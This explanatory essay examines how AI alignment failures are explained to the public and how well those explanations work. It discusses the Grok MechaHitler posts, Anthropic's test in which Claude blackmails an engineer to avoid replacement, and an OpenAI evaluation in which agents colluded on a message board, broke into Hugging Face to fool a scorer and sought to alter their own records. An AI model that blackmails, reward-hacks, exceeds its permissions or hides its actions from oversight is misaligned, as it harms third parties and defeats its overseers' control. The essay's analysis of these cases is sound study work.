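80,000 Hours released its video in October 2025, and it had 2.7 million views by late December. The presenter, Aric Floyd, tells the story as an investigation. He starts with the unnoticed update, shows the posts, and then returns to their cause, which gives him a reason to explain how a chatbot works. He compares the first stage of training to school and the second to training for a job, then lists the points at which Musk could have intervened. Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention, but it only instructs the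 model to show a different side of its personality, without changing the model itself.

The video is a good correction to the belief that somebody must have programmed the posts, because it shows that xAI could write an instruction without knowing what it would do. It also suggests why the posts got worse during the day. At first Grok would praise Hitler and then condemn him, but people shared the praise, and Grok may have found it when it searched X for its next reply.

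The video is less convincing when it uses the incident to argue that nobody can find the cause of an AI's behaviour. In it, Nate Soares repeats that AIs are "grown, not crafted" and says that engineers can't look for a "threaten reporters" line in the code. But viewers have just heard that xAI traced the posts to written instructions, so Grok is an awkward example. The goblins in ChatGPT would have suited his point better, since no instruction had mentioned them.

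Floyd blames xAI's "maniacal sense of urgency", a phrase from its former chief engineer, and says that at the time the company had never published any safety research and seemed to have only two people working on safety. He says that after Tay, it was "utterly predictable" that trolls would pile on. But he later says that "No one anywhere had an intention" for Grok to become a harasser and a neo-Nazi, and adds, "It just happened." Someone who remembers only that line could easily and mistakenly think he excuses the company.

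In its review of the project, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that some viewers thought the video gave too much benefit of the doubt and was wrong to say nobody intended the behaviour. One commenter wondered whether the video was generous to Musk for legal reasons. Others thought it was too hard on him.

The objection is partly right. Some users did want Grok to talk like a Nazi and spent the day provoking it. The video shows an old post in which the account that introduced the name MechaHitler promised to keep breaking things until Tay came back. People at xAI had also chosen to make Grok blunter and less politically correct. In its post launching the video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, 80,000 Hours describes the accidental prompt as "surprisingly similar to the intended one". But there is no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted the chatbot to praise Hitler, and if Floyd meant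 only that, his claim is well supported.

The posts can reflect both human fault and an unintended effect of training. xAI let old instructions reach a public chatbot two months after promising tighter checks on its prompts, and left the chatbot running for about seven hours after the Steinberg exchange. A careful company could have prevented this. But Grok could make the remark about Jewish surnames without anyone at xAI writing it. A better check on the update would probably have kept Grok from posting the remark that day, without removing whatever in the weights made it possible.

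## From staged blackmail tests to real break-ins, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders could see Grok's posts but had to guess at the cause. Researchers who stage a failure have less to guess at, because they know what the model read and what instructions it had, but people may suspect them of arranging the result. The AI company Anthropic faced this suspicion over a test in which its model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair.

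### The blackmail test

The test comes from *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Anthropic had Claude act as an assistant at a made-up company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace Claude, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

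Claude often threatened to expose the engineer if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the models normally refused harmful requests, but sometimes blackmailed people or helped with corporate espionage when they couldn't reach their goals otherwise. In an extreme scenario, some let fictional people die.

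The press covered the results immediately. Fortune (2025) wrote that headlines "blared" that Claude "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". PC Gamer based its headline on the 84% figure and explained further down in the article that the figure "requires context".

The figure applies only to a model that is already cornered in this way. The chance that a model blackmails someone in ordinary use is roughly

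$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{cornered})\times P(\text{cornered})$$

and Anthropic's test measured only the first factor on the right. Suppose that one conversation in ten million puts a model in such a position (an invented number). Blackmail would then occur in about one conversation in twelve million, and someone who took 84% for the chance that Claude will blackmail its user would be wrong by a factor of ten million.

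### The objection that the researchers arranged it

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, dismissed the follow-up study about a year after it appeared. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he claims the researchers had to revise the prompt over 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He says blackmail was the only logical outcome of the scenario. "The AI is not scheming," he says, but following a form of instruction. This is close to a deliberate-design reading, in which the testers made the machine behave badly.

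Sacks was responding to Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud. She had said that in the study every model "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter. This describes the blackmail test poorly, because Anthropic itself had given Claude the emails.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, make a more careful version of the objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found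 that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming repeat some of the same mistakes. Many rely on striking anecdotes or lack a proper comparison. They also use words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest a human mind. In the blackmail study, the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Such a test shows that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how likely the model is to blackmail anyone in a less contrived situation.

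Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that some results are alarming only because of the story around them. Their example is a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between the two, but a model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down can be taken as evidence that AI threatens humanity. Researchers could check this by testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

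Sacks claims more than the evidence supports. Claude did something other than blackmail in 16% of the runs, so blackmail wasn't the only possible outcome, and nobody had instructed it to threaten anyone. If he is right about the 200 revisions, the rates describe a scenario that researchers selected because it produced blackmail, so they aren't evidence of typical behavior. But engineers also stage car crashes to learn what happens to passengers when a car hits a wall, and those tests are useful even though they don't measure how often drivers hit walls.

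Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a good reason not to infer much about Claude's character, but it is less reassuring about what Claude might do. Unlike an actor, a model may not know when the play is over, and if it has access to a real email account, any threat it sends is real whether or not it is playing a part.

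Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) have since partly tested this complaint about human-like language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited neutral articles about AI into two versions, one with human-like language and one without, and found that both had much the same effect on the views of 718 American readers. Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, which probably included Anthropic's account of the blackmail study. Afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and thought worse of AI's effect on society.

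Those 97 readers didn't noticeably change their minds about how responsible users and developers are for harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their confidence in testing changed. The data fitted a change in confidence about 37 times better than no change, but fitted no change in their views of developers' responsibility only about three times better than a change. If the result holds, alarming articles may make people trust the testers less without changing whom they blame.

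### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The later stages of training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Training Claude on examples of good behaviour wasn't enough to fix the problem, and the best results came from teaching Claude why the bad behaviour was wrong.

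This supports much of the critics' case, because a model that imitates stories about cornered machines is playing a familiar role. But Anthropic considers the imitation a training fault it had to fix, while Sacks sees it as a reason to ignore the test.

The explanation also makes a coding mistake an unlikely cause, since the people who wrote those stories weren't programming anything. Anthropic's statement includes its own failure to train the behaviour away, though the headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) might suggest the company was passing the blame to novelists. The statement gives only the company's belief, and doesn't show that removing those stories would have prevented the threats.

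The Next Web (2026) concluded that Claude had learned a pattern and the test had matched it, with nothing "mysterious in the way that a model genuinely having goals would be". That may be true, but the engineer would be no better off, and researchers who define goals by behaviour might still call the pattern a goal.

The analyst firm Forrester gave a similar explanation for earlier tests in which OpenAI models refused to shut down. Its *Gone Rogue?* argues that the models "acted exactly as they were trained to", and blames flawed incentives and ambiguous instructions. This usefully corrects anyone who imagines a machine that has come to life. However, "trained to" is as ambiguous as "told to". It can mean that the behaviour resulted from training, as Forrester intends, or that somebody deliberately trained the models to behave that way.

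### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, many of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

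OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in METR's tests a few weeks earlier.

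The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, they got there in several steps:

1. Many agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's makers estimate that the intended weakness can't be used in about 30 to 40% of the programs, which they had not planned.
2. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks.
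3. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any other method, and after reading a paper about ExploitGym they concluded that the scorer would check.
4. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would give them clues.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got the flag, so an agent could have just submitted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis than Wijk and colleagues do on agents looking for solutions online. But OpenAI agrees that many agents carried on for days after they had the right flag, and did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

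Unlike in the blackmail test, where researchers had written a story that led towards the threat, nobody had written a story leading to this attack, and the instructions ruled out what the agents did. One agent reasoned that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack soon joined in.

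Part of the critics' objection still applies. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, though not Hugging Face's, and had switched off some of the usual restrictions so that they could. It had also trained agents to work together in certain cases, so some may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Summerfield and colleagues would ask whether the agents were scheming or showing misplaced obedience, and the behavior of the agent that waited for "GO" looks more like misplaced obedience.

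They would also question how much a model's written reasoning reveals, because researchers disagree about whether it reflects what produces the model's actions. In this case, the agents' conduct supports the same conclusion as their written reasoning. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, which makes sense only if they treated those actions as something that could make them fail. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

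The records were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### How people explained the break-in

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the affair a "security incident during model evaluation". The phrase describes where the trouble began and what kind of specialist should deal with it, but not what the agents were trying to do.

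A week later Fortune (2026) offered an explanation under the heading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped write his company's analysis and said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He was right to resist the idea of a vengeful machine. But the August findings contradict the first half of the heading, since some agents had explicitly written that they were attacking a third party without permission.

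By late August, Fortune (2026) was calling it a "rogue AI incident". A reader who saw only these two articles could have gone from seeing the agents as innocent tools to seeing them as rebellious machines within a month. Neither description fits, because the agents recognised a limit and went past it, but were still trying to pass a test.

Security specialists focused on OpenAI. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), IANS, which advises companies on security, described gaps in monitoring and governance, and warning signs that OpenAI had missed. Axios took the same approach in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and asked whether companies' testing environments can keep up with models that are good at finding security flaws.

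Willison (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face "accidental" in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The word fits OpenAI better than its agents. Nobody at the company wanted the attack, but hundreds of agents worked on it for about two days, dividing up the labour and reporting their progress.

One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. The two views are compatible, because an agent that attacks strangers to pass a test is alarming even if passing the test is its only goal.

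The incident also bears on Sacks's claim that, a year after the blackmail study, nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild". The agents broke into a real company, and the researchers who set up the test hadn't meant to provoke an attack on it. This doesn't refute him outright, since no agent blackmailed anyone and the attack began inside a test.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* came closest to covering the whole case. It reported OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in.

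### Two separate questions

Most of these accounts answer one of two questions and leave the reader to assume that it settles the other. The first is why OpenAI failed to contain the agents, and the second is why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI answers them separately:

| | Why the agents got out | Why they tried |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's findings | Unknown flaws in software around the test; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning; early warnings that did not reach the right people | Reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals |
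| OpenAI's repairs | Stronger isolation, monitoring of tests that involve capable models, clearer rules about who can stop a run | Rewards for stopping when a task is broken, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within permissions |
| A sign that the repairs work | Agents that try to get out fail | Agents that could get out don't try |

People who suspect carelessness can find plenty of evidence for it in the first column. One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. According to Willison, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging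 Face had already done so.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate how good the monitoring is, since the company improved it with hindsight during the investigation.

In one case OpenAI found in training, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but found a way to copy the original, and it received a high reward. Such elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

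Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If admitting defeat earns nothing in training, a model does better to try even a cheat that is very unlikely to work, just as a chatbot does better to guess when "I don't know" earns no points. OpenAI now gives some reward for recognising that a task is broken. This works only if the graders know which tasks are broken, and ExploitGym's makers hadn't known which of theirs were.

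People at OpenAI were also at fault in the second column, because they designed the rewards and did not catch the cheating in time, but this is a different fault from leaving a test environment open.

### What "misconfiguration" explains

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July 2026, that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that somebody can find and correct. It sounds like a bug, so it fits very well with the view that alignment failures are programming mistakes.

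A wrong setting can explain how a model in a test reached a real organisation, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model attacked that organisation. The exception would be a model that was told to attack a practice target and mistook a real company for it. The wrong setting would then explain most of what happened, leaving the question of whether the model should have noticed. This exception doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, because their instructions limited them to one weakness in one program and several had recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.

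A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Let $n$ be the number of agents, $a$ the chance that an agent tries to break out, and $b$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of break-outs is

$$n \times a \times b$$

With 20,000 agents, $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 0.1% (the numbers are invented, though OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents), the result is 0.2, or one break-out in every five such tests. Correcting the configuration reduces $b$. If $b$ falls to zero, there are no break-outs, but 200 agents still try in every test. (The real risk was higher than this simple model suggests, because agents on the board shared whatever they discovered.)

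Containment is also mostly limited to tests. People who use AI agents at work often give them access to email, files and programming accounts, because the agents would be of little use without it. There, $b$ is close to one for many kinds of harm, so safety depends almost entirely on $a$.

The two questions aren't completely independent. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100. So written instructions and product settings can affect whether a model tries, as well as whether it succeeds, which gives some support to people who blame the set-up. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave two of the 200 agents trying, and at OpenAI the main message board began with a single agent asking for help.

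The outside investigators could not say how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the events of late June and early July. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out, after incidents like this one, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until one is done, the only public explanation of the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI.

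## Whether the explanations work

When someone explains an alignment failure to the public, people may see the explanation, understand how the failure came about, change their opinion of AI, or take some action. They may do some of these without the others. A viewer could finish a video about Grok more worried, write to a politician, and still believe that somebody at xAI typed in the antisemitism. Only understanding corrects that belief, and researchers have measured it much less than the other three outcomes.

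### Reach

80,000 Hours published unusually complete figures for its first two long videos. One presents AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, and the other is about Grok's MechaHitler posts.

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Stated cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
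| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. (The original table dates the views to December 2024, which must be a slip, since both videos came out in 2025. The $0.39 is also slightly off, because $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is about $0.42.)

Each video averaged about nine minutes of watch time per view, based on total hours divided by views. That is long enough to explain how training shapes a chatbot, but someone who left the MechaHitler video a third of the way through may have seen what Grok wrote without hearing the explanation.

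80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, the MechaHitler video cost between $1.17 and $117 per equivalent hour of reading. When a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure and so didn't know how much impact it was having.

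The 14,500 comments under the MechaHitler video can't fill this gap. The video had only about one comment for every 190 views, and people who argue about whether xAI meant Grok to behave that way are probably not typical viewers.

### Comparing one channel with another

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to go beyond counting views. Chen works on Manifund, which funds videos about AI safety, and wanted better estimates of what the money achieves. Their measure is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

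$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views}\times\text{length}\times\text{share watched}\times Q_a\times Q_f\times Q_m$$

The first three terms give the total minutes watched. The other three are ratings:

- $Q_a$ is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more.
- $Q_f$ is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well it gets across and how important it is. An average video by Robert Miles counts as 1.
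- $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how close the message is to the one the rater most wants people to hear.

Suppose that 100,000 people watch 33% of a 20-minute video that cost $5,000 to make, for a total of 660,000 minutes. If a rater gives the video 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, the combined multiplier is 1.5. The result is 990,000 quality-adjusted minutes, or 198 per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch put good channels at about 150 to 300 per dollar, so this video looks like a sound investment.

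Suppose a second rater, judging the same video and the same viewers, halves each of the three ratings. The result falls by a factor of eight, to about 25 per dollar. This is roughly what Chen and Abramovitch estimate for a Super Bowl advertisement, one of the poor bargains they use for comparison.

They call the message rating perhaps the most subjective, and invite readers to put their own numbers into the spreadsheet. One creator they rated did so publicly. He complained that their ratings made his YouTube videos 60 times worse than Miles's, although his second most watched video was an interview with Miles. He also said they had badly undercounted the minutes people spent on his TikTok clips and overstated his costs, and that correcting this raised his score from 18 to 389 per dollar. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the size of the correction suggests even the factual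 half of the formula was unreliable.

One reason Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly was that a few people told him they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos. Their accounts are evidence of influence, but they come from people who are already interested in the subject. Abramovitch was unlikely to hear from viewers who came away confused.

The fidelity rating comes closest to measuring understanding. But a rater assigns it by deciding how much of one video is worth a minute of another, without asking viewers what they learned. A clear and entertaining video could score well even if most of its audience still thought AI systems fail because of faulty code.

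### Action

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, by the same creator, objects to using watch time at all. It quotes Michael Dickens, who suspects that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Under the formula, one person who watches for 100 minutes counts as much as ten people who watch for ten minutes each. If the value of watching for $t$ minutes grew like $\ln(1+t)$ instead, the ten people's viewing would be worth about five times as much.

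Abramovitch replied that hardly anybody acts because of a video of a minute or less. Both sides are partly right about explaining alignment failures. CoinRun takes more than a few seconds to explain, but somebody who has understood it gains little from a second hour on the subject.

The creator replied that if Abramovitch really wants people to act, he should count actions. In May 2025 Siliconversations, a relatively unknown YouTube channel, urged its viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A film that ControlAI made with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, according to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only about 0.14 per 100 views for that film.

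The creator thinks the difference arose because Siliconversations devoted the whole video to sending the email instead of leaving a link below a general explanation. That is plausible, but the two audiences probably differed as well, and the figures for the larger film come from conversations with the people involved. Action is also a poor guide to whether viewers understood the explanation. Siliconversations advertised that writing to a representative takes 17 seconds, and someone can do that while believing that a careless programmer is the whole problem. They might ask for a law that makes companies check their code.

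### Changed opinions

Researchers know most about how messages affect opinions, because they can assign messages at random and compare the results. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report what is probably the largest such test. According to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks in three online experiments.

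Warnings about human extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms that AI already causes. This answers the common objection that talking about misaligned AI distracts people from what companies are doing now. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, points out that Hoes described the extinction warnings as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against her finding.

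*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, explains the limits of this result. The result concerns individual readers and doesn't show whether such warnings divert governments or research funders. It also doesn't show what people think causes the danger. A reader could, for example, become more afraid of an AI catastrophe because they expect a madman to program the AI.

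Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They want the public involved in governing AI, so they have reason to prefer whichever message worries people most, whether or not it explains anything.

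A live event can change opinions too. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), they asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

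The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident without making them better informed. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. People who had just listened to him may also have felt some pressure to agree.

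The talk seems to have changed newcomers' views more easily than reading changed the views of the experts in Field's survey. But Field divided the experts among four readings, with only about 22 people for each, and so could have missed even a fairly large effect.

Articles can also change how people talk about AI. Hou and colleagues asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, once before reading articles and once after. Those who read about severe dangers described the chatbot in more human terms the second time. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report, about 2.7, is usually considered weak. If the effect is real, frightening explanations may encourage readers to imagine that AI has a human mind.

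### Understanding

Many people may never come across an explanation of how a chatbot produces its answers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release. They rarely found an explanation that these models generate text, unlike older tools that retrieve existing information.

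Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether such an explanation helps. They drew partly on the "mental models" approach to risk communication, whose premise is that a warning is useful when it fits into a person's understanding of how a hazard arises. Practitioners typically describe how experts understand the hazard, interview laypeople to learn how they understand it, and write a message about the differences that matter for the decisions laypeople face.

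Experts explain an alignment failure by how training on particular data, with a particular objective, set the weights that produce the behaviour. Laypeople picture a programmer writing code that produces the behaviour. A useful message would therefore concentrate on training, the step missing from the lay picture. The warning "AI can make mistakes" fits both pictures, so it can't correct the lay one. A reader who believes that people wrote all of a chatbot's behaviour will take the warning to mean that those people made mistakes.

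The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the generic warning, in small print under a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. One set of people got cards about general risks, and another got cards about risks specific to health. Some people in each set also got cards about how language models work, which explained, for instance, that a model generates text by probability and that its answers are hard to trace to sources. Everyone then went through the same five health conversations with the simulated chatbot and rated their trust in such tools.

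| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence about when to rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards against the generic warning | −0.45 (p < 0.001) | −0.14 (p = 0.23) |
| Health-specific cards against general ones | −0.26 (p = 0.02) | +0.06 (p = 0.69) |
| Cards with the mechanism against cards without it | −0.21 (p = 0.07) | −0.06 (p = 0.77) |

(The effects are in standard deviations. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.)

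The risk cards lowered trust more than the generic warning did, but explaining the mechanism as well had no clearly detectable further effect. In a second statistical test, the mechanism's effect on trust was barely significant, so the explanation may have a small effect that a larger experiment would confirm. Everybody who read about the mechanism also read the risk cards, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation by itself works better than a generic warning.

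This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining training will change minds, but the study tested that idea only weakly. The researchers based the cards on published lists of risks, not on interviews about what these participants misunderstood. They also measured trust and confidence, and people can lose trust in a chatbot without learning anything about it. After reading several bad answers, for example, someone may conclude that the company's programmers are worse than they had thought.

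Before showing participants the cards, Zhou, Tu and colleagues asked them to pick the statement that best describes a language model. They used this and one other question to sort people by how much they already knew. Asking the first question again afterwards could have measured whether the cards improved understanding, but they don't report repeating either one. Participants who knew more felt more confident about when to rely on AI if they had read the cards. Among those who knew less, who seem the most likely to have the wrong picture of a chatbot, the cards reduced trust more but made no difference to confidence.

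Lima and colleagues came closer to testing the misunderstanding by asking whether a developer had explicitly programmed a hospital system's decision. Their two-sentence explanation barely changed the answers. Nobody seems to have tried a longer explanation with a similar question.

### A direct test

A researcher could measure the misunderstanding by describing an AI failure and asking, "If a competent programmer had read all the code that people wrote for this system, would they have found the problem?" Participants would answer yes, no or not sure, and give a one-sentence reason. They would then watch an explainer, such as a short film about CoinRun, and answer the same question about an unfamiliar failure.

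The unfamiliar case matters because people who have just been told that nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to ignore the coin can repeat this without understanding it. The skin cancer program that relied on rulers in photographs would be a good second case. It does not involve games, but somebody who has understood CoinRun should be able to work out that the problem was in the training pictures rather than the code. The boat race would be a poor choice, because a programmer who read the code might well have noticed that it rewarded points rather than finishing the race.

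Participants should also get an ordinary bug, such as a shop's website that charges customers twice. Otherwise the test would reward an explainer for teaching people to answer "no" to everything. A simple score is

$$D = P(\text{no}\mid\text{training failure}) - P(\text{no}\mid\text{bug})$$

which is high only if people can tell the two apart. With invented results, it would work like this:

| | "No" for the training failure | "No" for the bug | D |
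|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explainer | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| After an explainer that makes people blame training for everything | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After an explainer that teaches the difference | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

Both explainers make people far more likely to be right about the training failure, but only the second improves their understanding.

The Harvard survey shows why a comparison group is necessary. People may give a better answer the second time just because the first question made them think. Researchers could randomly assign participants to the explainer, a general warning of the same length, or a film about something else. Hou and colleagues used different but comparable scenarios before and after their articles, which stops people from repeating an earlier answer. They did not vary the order of the scenarios between participants, and recommend that later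 studies do. Without that variation, people could appear to have learned something when the second scenario was just easier.

Such a test would not have to be very large. Suppose that 30% of people give the right answer about the training failure after the unrelated film and 45% do so after the explainer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold, each group would need about

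$$n = \frac{7.84\,\bigl[0.30\times0.70+0.45\times0.55\bigr]}{(0.45-0.30)^2}\approx 160$$

people, or 480 in all, slightly fewer than took part in the experiment on health warnings. Researchers would need more to compare two good explainers with each other, and would have to ask again some weeks later to find out whether people remember what they learned.

They should also ask whether the company could have found the problem by testing the system before release. A person who has learned that reading the code would not have helped may wrongly conclude that the company could have done nothing. In the skin cancer case, the engineers could have tested the program on the same lesions with and without a ruler.
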